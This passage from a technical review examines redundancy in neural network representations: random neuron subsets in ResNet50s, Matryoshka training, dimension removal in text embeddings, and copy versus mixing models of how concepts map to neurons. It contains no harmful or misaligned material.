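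CKA has another known weakness, though it probably matters less here. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show that uncorrected CKA can be close to 1 even for unrelated random numbers if there are many more neurons than images (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*). An approximation they quote gives only about 0.08 for random numbers with 10,000 images (the size of the CIFAR10 test set) and layers of 410 and 2,048 neurons.

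### What makes a layer more or less redundant

Nanda and colleagues found diffused redundancy in every type of architecture they tested, but its extent depended heavily on how the network was trained. Adversarial training, which trains a network to resist small image changes chosen to make it fail, increased the redundancy. The increase was largest when the total change to an image was limited, and smaller when the change to each pixel was limited separately.

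Vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes, were more redundant than those pre-trained on the usual, smaller ImageNet, although the size of the difference varied with the downstream task. Redundancy is less surprising in a vision transformer than in a ResNet, because the vision transformer's basis is close to non-privileged.

Layer width matters most clearly when the layer is very narrow. Nanda and colleagues compared ResNet50s trained on ImageNet whose last layers ranged from 8 to 2,048 neurons, and diffused redundancy disappeared in the eight-neuron layer. Eight neurons that were only on or off could form just 256 patterns, too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the network has to use fine differences in the activations of all eight. Diffused redundancy therefore requires a layer with more neurons than the task needs.

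The narrow networks came from research on Matryoshka representations, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022), the goal is a representation that one can shorten by cutting off the end. The first 8 neurons must work as a representation by themselves, and so must the first 16, the first 32 and so on up to all 2,048. Training adds up the classification errors at each of these sizes:

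$$L = \sum_{m \in \{8, 16, 32, \ldots, 2048\}} L_m(h_1, \ldots, h_m)$$

Here *L<sub>m</sub>* is the error of a classifier that sees only the first *m* neurons. Ordinary networks don't have this structure by default, and retraining only their last linear layer did not give good results at the smallest sizes.

A Matryoshka network is a useful test of diffused redundancy because its training favors particular neurons. The first eight take part in every term of the sum, while the last 1,024 take part in only one. A random subset usually misses most of the first few neurons, but Nanda and colleagues found that random subsets still did fairly well. The subsets were also substantially similar to the full layer, though less so than in ordinary or adversarially trained ResNets. Putting the most useful information first reduced the redundancy among the other neurons but did not eliminate it.

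They also tried two training methods that should affect how neurons share information, and both had almost no effect on diffused redundancy. One was dropout, which might increase diffused redundancy because it forces a network to cope with missing neurons. They trained ResNet50s with dropout rates from 10% to 80% in the penultimate layer. The other method, DeCov, penalizes a network when the activations of different neurons rise and fall together.

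Nanda and colleagues take this as further evidence that diffused redundancy is a natural property of learned representations. The dropout result is fairly convincing because it covers eight rates. The DeCov result is harder to interpret because they used only one penalty strength. If the penalty made the neurons much less correlated, the redundancy can't consist mainly of neurons with near-identical activations, since DeCov would have removed those. But we learn little from the result about where the redundancy comes from if the correlations hardly changed.

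Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment at points throughout a ResNet50 and found redundancy in the middle layers as well as the penultimate layer. In the early layers, accuracy stopped improving after very few neurons. But accuracy with the full layer was also lower there, which makes the 90% target easier to reach. If a probe on a full early layer gets 50% of the images right, a subset needs only 45%.

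### Which classes lose accuracy

As with single-neuron removals, average accuracy can conceal large losses for particular classes. Nanda and colleagues measured how unequal the losses were with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |a_i - a_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{a}}$$

*a<sub>i</sub>* is the accuracy for class *i*, *n* is the number of classes, and *ā* is the average accuracy. The index is 0 if every class has the same accuracy.

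Suppose a probe on the full layer recognizes 90% of the images in each of ten classes, while a probe on a random subset of neurons recognizes 45% in two classes and 90% in the other eight. The subset's average is 81%, which is 90% of the original, so it meets the target despite losing half its accuracy on two classes. The Gini index rises from 0 to 0.09. If every class had fallen to 81% instead, the average would be the same but the index would still be 0.

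In the real experiments, inequality rose as Nanda and colleagues dropped more neurons. The Gini index alone would be weak evidence of this, because it divides by the average. If accuracy on two classes falls from 90% and 80% to 50% and 40%, the gap stays at 10 points, but the index nearly doubles. The coefficient of variation, their second measure, has the same problem.

They therefore also looked at the accuracy for each class. Accuracy was almost uniform across classes with the full layer, but removing neurons reduced it much more for a few classes than for the rest. With the smallest subsets, the probes gave nearly the same answer for every image.

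Every probe was newly trained, so these losses can't be explained by an old classifier failing to adapt, as the losses in the removal experiments could be. If a new probe still does badly on a class, either the remaining neurons have less usable information about that class, or the class is so similar to another that even a small loss of information causes confusion. In both cases, redundancy varies more across classes than average accuracy suggests. Keeping a random fifth of a layer to save memory may therefore lower overall accuracy only slightly but lower it a lot on a few classes.

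### Copies or enough information for the task

A random subset can do well because the layer contains several copies of everything, or because the downstream task needs only some of what the layer contains. A stricter experiment by Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, helps to distinguish these explanations. They also kept random subsets of the last hidden layer, but instead of training a new probe, they used the network's original output weights to classify images, as if the other neurons were zero.

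In very wide networks trained on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, they found something close to complete copies, which they call clones. One of their CIFAR10 networks had 512 neurons in the last hidden layer. Random subsets of more than about 100 had three properties:

- They still classified almost all of the training images correctly.
- A linear formula could reconstruct the activations of the whole layer from them almost perfectly.
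- The small errors in the reconstruction were unrelated from neuron to neuron, like random noise.

Above that size, adding neurons worked like taking more measurements of the same quantity. Quadrupling the number of neurons halved the part of the error that more neurons could remove.

But clones appeared only when the network fit its training images without error and was trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. ResNet50s trained on ImageNet didn't meet the first condition. When Doimo and colleagues widened the last layer to 8,192 neurons, four times the usual number, the network still got about 8% of its training images wrong and showed none of the signs of clones. Even a random half of that layer, 4,096 neurons, could not reconstruct all of the important variation in the rest.

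This is the best available evidence about what explains the CIFAR10 result. The ResNet50 that Nanda and colleagues used has only 2,048 neurons in this layer and was also trained on ImageNet, so a random 410 of them are very unlikely to be a copy of the whole. They lack some of the full layer's information. CIFAR10 doesn't need most of that information, but Flowers apparently needs more of it.

Later papers sometimes describe the finding in stronger terms. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) cites it as showing that information is spread across "many interchangeable units". One random group of 410 neurons did about as well as another on CIFAR10, but this doesn't mean that individual neurons are interchangeable. Two surveys of 410 randomly chosen voters will give much the same result, even though the voters have different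 opinions.

Nanda and colleagues report results about groups of neurons and the accuracy of new probes. They didn't examine what any individual neuron responds to, which would be necessary to show that neurons are interchangeable. They didn't match neurons with concepts, count how many neurons carry the same concept, or check whether the neurons in two successful subsets had anything in common.

There is some evidence that information becomes less tied to particular neurons during training. *Shannon observables* (2025) tracked how a network's neurons carried information about which digit an image shows. As training went on, more neurons carried this information redundantly, and preserving it depended less on any particular neuron. Classifying digits is an easy task with ten classes, like CIFAR10, so the same may not hold for information that only a few classes need.

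### A larger test in 2026

The closest recent follow-up covers many more models. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, tested 170 pre-trained vision models on six datasets, using a measure that avoids one weakness of comparing a part with the whole. A subset always has something in common with a layer that contains it. Raju instead splits the layer's neurons at random into two halves, so that the two sides share no neurons. Within each half, one computes how far apart every pair of images is:

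$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert\,\lVert x_j \rVert}$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* contains the activations of that half for image *i*. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances, averaged over 30 random splits. It is near 1 if both halves agree about which images are close together.

Unlike CKA, this score depends on which coordinates one splits. Raju rotated a representation so that its coordinates lined up with its main directions of variation. The rotated layer contained the same information, and its CKA with the original was exactly 1, but its random halves no longer matched and the score fell from 0.903 to nearly zero. This kind of redundancy therefore depends on how a layer spreads its information over individual neurons, which CKA between the two complete versions cannot detect.

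A model can transfer well with a low score. DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, transferred very well but was in the bottom quarter of the 170 models on five of the six datasets. Other models, including many trained to give similar representations to different views of the same picture, combined good transfer with high scores. Agreement between halves is a stricter requirement than good probe performance, because the two halves could each contain enough information for a task and still arrange the images differently. The DINOv2 result therefore doesn't contradict Nanda and colleagues, but it suggests that some of the most useful representations are less evenly spread than one would expect from a ResNet50's results on CIFAR10.

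Raju also trained linear probes on random subsets of neurons and measured how much their accuracy varied between subsets, which bears on the claim that almost any subset will do. The best predictor of this variation was how well the model's features suited the task, with better-suited features giving less variation. This held on all six datasets and fits the earlier finding that the critical mass depends on the task. Among models whose features suited the task equally well, those with higher agreement between halves also showed less variation on five of the six datasets. Raju found no significant relationship on the sixth, Flowers.

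## Random removal of dimensions in text embeddings

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) looked for redundancy in two language models, BERT and XLNet, three years before Nanda and colleagues drew random subsets in image models. Each language model has 13 layers with 768 coordinates per layer, or 9,984 in total. Dalvi and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, although they are part of the layers' outputs, not the inside of an MLP.

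Dalvi and colleagues first grouped neurons whose activations were strongly correlated and kept one random neuron from each group. This let them discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy. They then trained a linear probe for each task, ranked the neurons by the probe's weights, and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that kept 97% of the original performance. These sets had between 10 and 750 neurons. In BERT, labeling parts of speech took 290 neurons, while recognizing whether two questions ask the same thing took only 10. But for tasks about whole sentences, like this one, they had first trained the models further on the task itself, so those 10 neurons may encode something close to the final answer.

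As in image models, good performance with a small set of selected neurons is compatible with each concept having its own neuron. If everything a task needs were in 10 particular neurons, ranking the neurons would identify them, but a random half of the neurons would include all 10 only about once in 1,000 draws. Dalvi and colleagues count a neuron as redundant if the task doesn't need it.

### Removing half of the dimensions

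Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed random subsets of the coordinates, or dimensions, of text embeddings in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*. The researchers tested six text encoders, models that turn a text into a single embedding, with between 384 and 4,096 dimensions. They used 26 tasks, 12 in classification and 14 in retrieval, which means finding the documents that answer a query.

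A retrieval system embeds the query and every document, then ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to the query. Retrieval with some dimensions removed is in one way a harder test than training a new linear probe, because the system has to rank documents well without learning new weights for the remaining dimensions.

After losing a random half of their dimensions, the encoders kept between 95.4% and 98.2% of their classification performance, averaged over ten draws. In retrieval, five of the six kept at least 94.6%. The sixth, Contriever, kept 87.3%, an exception to the paper's headline figure of a loss under 10%. Results varied little from draw to draw, and removing the last half of the dimensions lowered performance about as little as removing a random half.

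### Three explanations that failed

Takeshita and colleagues tested three explanations from earlier research. One is that embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, pointing in similar directions and leaving much of the space unused. To test this, they trained BERT and T5 as encoders and saved copies during training. The training reduces crowding by pulling the embeddings of matching texts together and pushing others apart. If crowding were the explanation, embeddings with half their dimensions removed should have kept less of their performance as training went on, but the share they kept hardly changed. Its correlation with IsoScore, which is near 1 for evenly spread embeddings and near 0 for crowded ones, was −0.47 for T5 but 0.39 for BERT.

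The opposite signs are good evidence against a simple relationship, but the training changed the crowding very little, with IsoScore staying at around 0.07 to 0.08 for T5. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) reports much larger differences in encoders that receive an instruction along with the text. For the same Wikipedia texts, one encoder, gte-Qwen2, had an IsoScore of about 0.005 with classification instructions and 0.08 with retrieval instructions. The classification embeddings also varied in fewer independent directions, and removing dimensions harmed classification much less than retrieval.

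Tsukagoshi and Sasano therefore link crowding to redundancy. But four of their five classification tasks have only two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, so these tasks might need few dimensions no matter how the embeddings are spread. It remains unclear whether large differences in crowding matter.

The next explanation is that dimensions are correlated, so the remaining ones can replace those removed. Takeshita and colleagues measured the average correlation between dimensions on 10,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Again they found no consistent relationship with the share of performance kept (0.45 for T5 and −0.30 for BERT). This makes it unlikely that the dimensions are mostly near-copies of one another, but it doesn't rule out redundancy in general. For example, a dimension that is the sum of 100 independent others with equal variance correlates at only 0.1 with each, but can be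 reconstructed perfectly from all 100.

The results clearly contradict the last candidate explanation, which was that a few outlier dimensions with extreme average values determine performance almost by themselves. The six encoders had between 1 and 32 of these dimensions each. In five encoders, deleting them had about the same effect as deleting an equal number of ordinary dimensions. In the sixth, E5-Mistral, deleting them slightly improved retrieval.

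### Dimensions that lower the score

To find their own explanation, Takeshita and colleagues deleted one dimension at a time. In E5-large, deleting any one of 430 of the 1,024 dimensions raised the average classification score. They call these degrading dimensions and found many in every encoder they tested. For retrieval, they used NanoBEIR, a small version of the BEIR benchmark.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Degrading in retrieval | Degrading in classification |
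|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 595 (77%) | 246 (32%) |
| Contriever | 768 | 498 (65%) | 398 (52%) |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 308 (30%) | 430 (42%) |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 2,652 (65%) | 1,932 (47%) |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 117 (30%) | 182 (47%) |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 204 (27%) | 277 (36%) |

The degrading dimensions are spread evenly through the embedding, so removing a random half discards both helpful and degrading dimensions, and the gains from removing the degrading ones offset much of the loss. When Takeshita and colleagues deleted only the degrading dimensions, Sentence-T5 did better at retrieval than with its full embedding, and Contriever's performance declined more slowly than when they cut off its last dimensions. Performance fell quickly when they deleted only the helpful dimensions.

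This test is weaker than it looks because the paper doesn't describe a separate set of queries for testing the chosen dimensions. Many of those dimensions may have helped only by luck, which is the same selection bias as in the 28-point figure from Zhou and colleagues.

The effects are small enough for luck to matter a lot. When Takeshita and colleagues deleted one ordinary dimension from E5-large, and repeated this with ten different dimensions, the retrieval scores had a standard deviation of 0.0004. NanoBEIR has 13 tasks with about 50 queries each, or 649 in all, according to *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026). The score, nDCG@10, rewards relevant documents for appearing near the top of the first ten results. If a query has one relevant document and it slips from first place to second, the score for that query falls from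 1 to 1/log<sub>2</sub>3, or 0.63. The average over all tasks then falls by

$$\frac{0.37}{50 \times 13} \approx 0.0006$$

So removing one dimension typically changes the score less than moving one document by one place for one query. Many queries may not contribute to the change. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) compared 14 systems for reordering search results and found that on 45.6% of NanoBEIR queries, this score separated few or none of them.

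*HAKARI-Bench* (2026) gives a more general estimate of the noise. It puts the margin of error for averages on similar small benchmarks at about 0.021, roughly 50 times the typical effect of deleting a dimension. That margin overstates the noise here because it reflects which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, while Takeshita and colleagues compared scores on the same tasks before and after each deletion. The sign of each effect is exact for the queries they used, but we don't know whether it would be the same for others.

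Every deletion is tested on the same queries, so the signs aren't independent. If they were independent coin tosses, MPNet would have about 384 degrading dimensions, and 595 would be practically impossible. But if the relevant document for one query is a very close second, roughly half of all deletions will move it into first place, and none can lower the score on that query much. A few near-ties like this could make most dimensions look degrading, or make most look helpful if the relevant document is narrowly ahead instead. This may partly explain why MPNet's share of degrading dimensions falls from 77% in retrieval to 32% in classification.

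Takeshita and colleagues also checked whether the same dimensions were degrading in different retrieval datasets. No dimension in any encoder was degrading in all 13, but more than 20% of MPNet's dimensions were degrading in five. They take this as a hint that one could identify harmful dimensions for a given domain. However, chance alone would produce a similar overlap. If each dimension had a 40% chance of being degrading in each dataset, independently of the others, about 22% would be degrading in exactly five datasets and almost none in all 13.

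A few dimensions do seem to be harmful in a more lasting way. E5-Mistral scored 0.651 in retrieval without its 32 outlier dimensions, compared with 0.626 without 32 others. The difference is equivalent to the relevant document moving from second place to first for about 44 queries. Takeshita and colleagues picked the outliers for their extreme values, not their effect on the score, so selection can't explain the gain. But the outliers make up less than 1% of the embedding, far less than the 65% that counted as degrading in the one-at-a-time test.

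### Harmful for one query

Random removal can work even if no dimension is harmful in general. Cosine similarity is a sum of one contribution per dimension, so a relevant document's lead over an irrelevant one is also a sum, and some of its terms are negative. Suppose there are 768 dimensions, and their contributions to the lead follow a bell curve with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The total lead is about 77, although 46% of the contributions are negative. In a random half of the dimensions, the expected lead is 38, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the relevant document stays ahead in about 99.7% of draws. For another query, the negative contributions could come from a different 46% of the dimensions.

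This keeps the central idea of Takeshita and colleagues, that a random half discards helpful and harmful contributions together, without requiring a fixed set of bad dimensions. Research on choosing dimensions separately for each query supports it. D'Erasmo, Campagnano and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of DIME*, treat each coordinate of a query's embedding as a true value θ<sub>i</sub> plus noise with variance ε². Keeping the coordinate costs an expected squared error of ε², while replacing it with zero costs θ<sub>i</sub>². It is therefore better to drop the coordinate whenever

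$$\theta_i^2 < \varepsilon^2$$

A dimension can thus carry real information about a query and still be worth leaving out.

D'Erasmo and colleagues estimate θ<sub>i</sub>² using documents that are probably relevant. For two of their three encoders, the method kept between 43% and 63% of the dimensions on average, and retrieval was at least as good as with the full embedding on all three test collections in their main comparison. For the third encoder, it kept more than 90%. Some of the improvement may come from information in these documents that the query lacks. *Learning to Select* (2026) trains a model to predict which dimensions matter for a query, so it doesn't need such documents at search time. It also reports consistent improvements.

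### Where removal does more damage

Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that the effect of removing dimensions depends heavily on the type of task. They kept only the first dimensions of each embedding, and random subsets gave the same general trends. The classification score of gte-Qwen2 barely fell when they cut its 3,584 dimensions to 8. With only two dimensions it scored 76.34, slightly above the 75.69 that E5-large reached with all 1,024. Retrieval was more sensitive. Keeping 512 of gte-Qwen2's dimensions lowered its score by about 1.5 points, and performance kept falling as they removed more. The same was true of similarity tasks, which compare the similarity of two embeddings with human ratings of how similar the two sentences are.

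Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, confirm that retrieval is generally the most sensitive to compression. With gte-Qwen2, retrieval was already getting worse at 1,024 dimensions, while classification and similarity stayed nearly flat down to 256. The contrast between retrieval and classification is therefore well supported, but the fragility of similarity tasks depends more on the encoder and on how many dimensions one removes. A likely reason for the contrast is that a two-class task can succeed with a single direction, while a search has to separate the right document from many others, some of them very similar.

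Removing dimensions can make text generation fail almost completely. Takeshita and colleagues deleted the first or last half of the final hidden vector in the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with the matching weights that turn this vector into scores for the next word. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 71.8% to 70.9%, and Llama's fell from 68.1% to about 58%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems which the models answer by generating text, both models' accuracy fell from about 76% to between 1% and 5%.

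Answering a multiple-choice question only requires comparing a few options, while a worked solution is a long chain in which each word depends on the earlier ones. If a solution takes 100 words and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, the whole solution is right only 0.6% of the time.

One apparent success in this experiment is also doubtful. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which about half of the questions have no answer, the halved models seemed to keep at least 96% of their performance. But both models scored exactly 50.07 whichever half was deleted, and a model could get that score by labeling every question unanswerable.

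Even in retrieval, removing dimensions noticeably hurts performance when few are left. For five of the six encoders, performance fell below 80% of the original once 80% of the dimensions were removed. The earlier example with 768 dimensions shows the same pattern. With a random tenth of the dimensions, the relevant document ranks above a given competing document in only about 82% of draws, and a real search includes many competing documents.

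Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, offer a theoretical reason for sudden failures. They consider lists of comparisons of the form "item *i* is closer to *j* than to *k*". They prove that, for any *D* of at least 240, some lists fit perfectly into *D* dimensions, but no embedding with fewer than a certain constant fraction of *D* dimensions can satisfy many more than half of their comparisons, the share that random guessing satisfies. The proof uses random comparisons, which lack the regularities of real texts, so it shows that a collapse can happen but not where it will happen for a given encoder.

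Matryoshka training makes the first part of an embedding work by itself, so it should help most when the last dimensions are cut off. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) tested this with five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they used Matryoshka training. The ordinary encoders did as well or better in almost every comparison until about 80% of the dimensions were gone. Beyond that point, the Matryoshka encoders had a growing advantage. These encoders were fairly small and had a modest training set, but eight public models of up to about 5 billion parameters also showed no clear benefit from Matryoshka training at moderate levels of truncation.

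Matryoshka training does change where the information is. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) found that in three Matryoshka encoders, the first dimensions grouped texts by topic better than the last dimensions or a shuffled selection, especially when few dimensions were kept. Embeddings therefore don't need this ordering to withstand moderate removal, but it helps them withstand heavy removal.

### Why a coordinate of an embedding is a weaker test

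These results are weaker evidence about single neurons than the ResNet50 results, because the basis of a text embedding is close to non-privileged. Rotating all the embeddings together changes no ranking, and Kisako and colleagues use this when they rotate shortened embeddings to spread the variation evenly before rounding the numbers. But the one-at-a-time test would produce a different list of degrading dimensions after a rotation. The encoder's training usually compares embeddings only by their similarity, so it does little to align concepts with individual coordinates.

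A text embedding could still work well after random removal of dimensions even if every concept had a separate direction. Suppose a concept's direction is spread evenly over 768 coordinates. A random half of the coordinates keeps half of the direction's squared length. The signal for that concept weakens along with the signals for all the others, so the ranking may hardly change. In ResNet50's penultimate layer, by contrast, each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so a concept could plausibly have its own neuron, and a random fifth of the layer would usually leave that neuron out.

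For the same reason, looking for harmful directions makes more sense than looking for harmful coordinates. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) removed directions that mainly represent very common words from the embeddings of language models not trained as encoders. This improved benchmark scores by up to 14.1%. In models that embed both images and text, *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) found that removing certain noise directions did not affect image classification, while removing the same number of random directions usually made it worse.

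The coordinates aren't completely arbitrary, however. A random rotation would have spread the extreme values in E5-Mistral's outlier dimensions across the whole embedding, so something in the model's architecture or training must favor those coordinates. Matryoshka training also treats early coordinates differently from late ones. But if the shortest part it trains has 64 coordinates, rotating those 64 among themselves doesn't change any similarity used in training, so a single coordinate still doesn't need its own meaning.

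## What transfer from random subsets shows about single neurons

A new probe often does nearly as well on a random fifth of a layer as on the whole layer, which looks like a refutation of the idea that each concept has its own neuron. Written out, the argument is:

1. If every concept has exactly one neuron, removing a random 80% of the neurons removes about 80% of the concepts.
2. The downstream task needs those concepts.
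3. Accuracy barely falls.
4. Therefore some concepts must be in more than one neuron.

The argument's opening arithmetic is sound. If 1,000 of a layer's 2,048 neurons each carried a different concept, a random 410 neurons would usually include 180 to 220 of those 1,000. The small drop in accuracy is also well established, at least for ResNet50 on CIFAR10. The argument's weak point is its claim that the task needs the missing concepts.

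### How much a ten-class task needs

Suppose a task required ten particular concepts, with no substitutes. If each concept were encoded by a single neuron, a random fifth of the layer's neurons would include all ten only about once in ten million draws. Good accuracy on the task from a random fifth would therefore show that the concepts are not each encoded by a single neuron.

CIFAR10 is probably not a task of this kind. The ResNet50 learned to distinguish more than 100 breeds of dog, but CIFAR10 has a single class for dogs, so losing the concepts that separate the breeds would have little or no effect on CIFAR10 accuracy.

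Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record a hundred neurons from a brain region with millions. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) analyzed 109 neurons from a monkey reaching towards eight targets. The activity varied in only about 7 dimensions. They calculated that such a simple task, with activity that changes smoothly, allows at most about 10.5 dimensions, however many similar neurons one records. The activity therefore had few dimensions largely because the task was simple. Ten easily distinguished classes may likewise use only a small part of what a layer can represent.

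Concepts can also substitute for one another. Suppose 500 neurons each carry a different concept, and each concept is slightly more common in pictures of frogs than in pictures of trucks. Let the two classes differ by δ standard deviations in each neuron's activation, with the neurons otherwise varying independently. If the two classes are equally common, the best linear probe on *m* of these neurons has an accuracy of

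$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{m}}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. With δ = 0.4, a single neuron gives 58% accuracy, all 500 give practically 100%, and a random 100 of them give 97.7%. Four fifths of the concepts have gone, and none of them had a second neuron, but accuracy has fallen by only about 2 points.

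Average accuracy hides large losses in a few classes and also doesn't measure how confident the probe is. If the probability that a probe gives to the right answer, "frog", drops from 95% to 55%, the answer still counts as correct.

Even when the argument succeeds, its conclusion may be weaker than it sounds. Suppose one neuron is an excellent bed detector, with δ = 4, while 2,000 others are very slightly more active when there is a bed, with δ = 0.2 each. The bed neuron alone correctly indicates whether there is a bed 97.7% of the time, and each of the others does so 54% of the time. But 400 of the others, chosen at random, together also reach 97.7%. By the earlier definition, 2,001 neurons carry the concept, so the concept is not disjoint, even though only one of those neurons is well described as a bed detector.

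### Why a new probe differs from an ablation

An ablation leaves the later weights unchanged, while a new probe learns weights for the remaining neurons. Suppose a layer has ten copies of a neuron that detects beds. Each adds 1 to a score when there is a bed, and the network reports a bed if the score exceeds 6. After eight copies are ablated, the score is only 2, and the network misses every bed. A new probe on the two remaining copies can multiply each by 5, which brings the score back to 10. The ablation shows that the network relied on the eight neurons as a group, even though the probe shows that they held no information that the other two lacked.

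A fully trained probe on a subset of neurons should do at least as well on the network's original task as the network's old weights do on that subset, because the probe could learn those same weights. Good performance with the old weights is therefore a stronger result than good performance with a probe. Doimo and colleagues found this stronger result in their wide CIFAR10 networks and in a CIFAR100 network, where about 200 of 1,024 neurons were enough to classify nearly all the training images.

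One of the CIFAR10 networks reached zero training error after about 160 epochs, and random subsets of 128 of its neurons reached it roughly 20 epochs later. A new probe might have succeeded on those subsets earlier, because it doesn't need the old weights to suit every subset.

*Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* also tested removal without a new probe. CLIP and SigLIP models embed pictures and texts in the same space and classify a picture by finding the class name with the most similar embedding. In CLIP ViT-L/14, removing a random 164 of the 768 directions lowered top-five accuracy on ImageNet from 91.2% to 89.3%, averaged over 500 draws. Removing the 164 directions that varied least lowered it only to 91.1%. In SigLIP2 ViT-L/16, the corresponding test removed 405 of 1,024 directions. Random removal cost 5.1 points, and removing the least variable directions cost 0.6. (An appendix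 states that this model can benefit slightly from random removal, which is hard to square with the average loss of 5.1 points.)

Random removal therefore does some harm when nothing can adapt to it. The losses might come from missing information or from a fixed similarity measure that uses the remaining information poorly. Training a probe on the remaining directions would show which. Either way, we can learn little about single neurons from these results, because the basis of these embeddings is close to non-privileged.

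### Copies and mixtures

If concepts aren't disjoint, they could still be arranged in very different ways. In one simple model, every concept has *r* identical neurons. If each neuron stays in the subset with probability *p*, a concept disappears only when all of its copies do, so

$$P(\text{concept survives}) = 1 - (1-p)^r$$

At *p* = 0.2, a concept survives with a probability of 0.20 if it has one neuron, 0.89 if it has ten and 0.99 if it has twenty. Every neuron in this layer is perfectly interpretable. The label "bed" is right for each of the bed neurons, but it would be wrong to assume from the label that the layer has only one.

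If each concept is copied across 20 neurons, a layer of 2,048 neurons has room for only 102 concepts. One can also estimate the number of copies from the diffused redundancy scores, on the crude assumption that accuracy is proportional to the number of surviving concepts. On CIFAR10, the ResNet50 reached 90% of its full accuracy with a tenth of its neurons, which would take about 22 copies of each concept. On Flowers, it needed four fifths of its neurons to reach that level, which corresponds to about 1.4 copies.

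The same layer can't have both 22 and 1.4 copies of every concept. CIFAR10 may depend on concepts with more copies, but many of the apparent copies are probably substitutes, meaning neurons that detect different signs of the same class. The formula doesn't distinguish copies from substitutes, because a random subset is as likely to miss ten copies of one frog neuron as to miss ten neurons for ten different signs of a frog.

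Some small networks come close to the copy model. In *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026), each neuron settles on one "mode" from a fixed set that comes from the mathematical symmetry of the task, so one can count how many distinct modes a network contains. The counts mostly follow an occupancy model, which predicts how many boxes will contain at least one ball if balls land in boxes at random. For *C* concepts and *d* neurons, the expected number of concepts with at least one neuron is

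$$C\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{C}\right)^d\right)$$

With 200 concepts, 410 neurons would cover about 87% of them, close to the 89% they would cover if each concept had exactly ten copies. The occupancy model, which has no adjustable settings, explained about 91% of the variation in the number of modes. But the number of modes predicted performance poorly, explaining 59% of the variation in the network's error across problems of different sizes, compared with 92% for layer width.

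In the other simple model, no neuron has a concept of its own. The layer encodes *q* signals, and each of its *d* neurons is a different random weighted sum of all of them, plus some noise:

$$h = As + \varepsilon$$

Here *s* is the list of signals, *A* is a table of random weights with one row per neuron, and ε is the noise. Each neuron gives one equation about the signals, so any *m* neurons are generally enough to recover all the signals if *m* is at least *q*.

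For example, three neurons could carry two signals as *a* = *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>, *b* = *s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub> and *c* = *s*<sub>1</sub> + 2*s*<sub>2</sub>. A network could read *s*<sub>1</sub> as (*a* + *b*)/2. If we set *b* to zero, the old weights give (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>)/2, which mixes the two signals. A new probe can use 2*a* − *c* instead, which equals *s*<sub>1</sub>, but this reading is noisier. If the neurons have independent noise of variance σ², the original reading has a variance of σ²/2 and the new one has 5σ², ten times as much.

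Keeping only a random subset of neurons usually does less harm in a large layer. When *m* is much larger than *q*, the noise variance with *m* neurons is about *d*/*m* times as large as with all *d*, so keeping a fifth of the layer multiplies it by about five. If the weights in *A* follow a bell curve, the exact ratio is (*d* − *q* − 1)/(*m* − *q* − 1). For 410 of 2,048 neurons, this is 5.2 with 20 signals and 16 with 300, and it grows rapidly as the number of signals approaches 410.

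*On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) derives a similar condition for decoding behavior from noisy brain recordings. The number of neurons one must record depends on the number of dimensions in the signal, the noise and the number of examples, but hardly at all on the total number of neurons in the circuit.

The two models can produce very similar accuracy curves. The table shows the accuracy of detecting a concept present in half of the pictures. In the copy model, the concept has 15 neurons, and the probe guesses if none of them is left. In the mixing model, there are few signals, and the concept shifts the full layer's reading by eight standard deviations of the noise.

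| Share of neurons kept | Copy model | Mixing model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 81% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 98% | 96% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Yet the neurons are very different. In the mixing model, if there are 100 signals of equal strength, a neuron's typical correlation with any one of them is about 0.1. The images that activate it most might appear to share a theme, but no single concept would describe the neuron well.

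Gao and colleagues write that the properties that make a brain region easy to sample also make it questionable to try to understand every neuron. This is reasonable if the neurons are mixtures, and they had evidence of mixing in motor cortex. But a layer of copies is just as easy to sample, and every neuron in it has a simple explanation. The success of random subsets is therefore not enough reason to give up on single neurons without separate evidence of mixing.

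### Subsets, principal components and random projections

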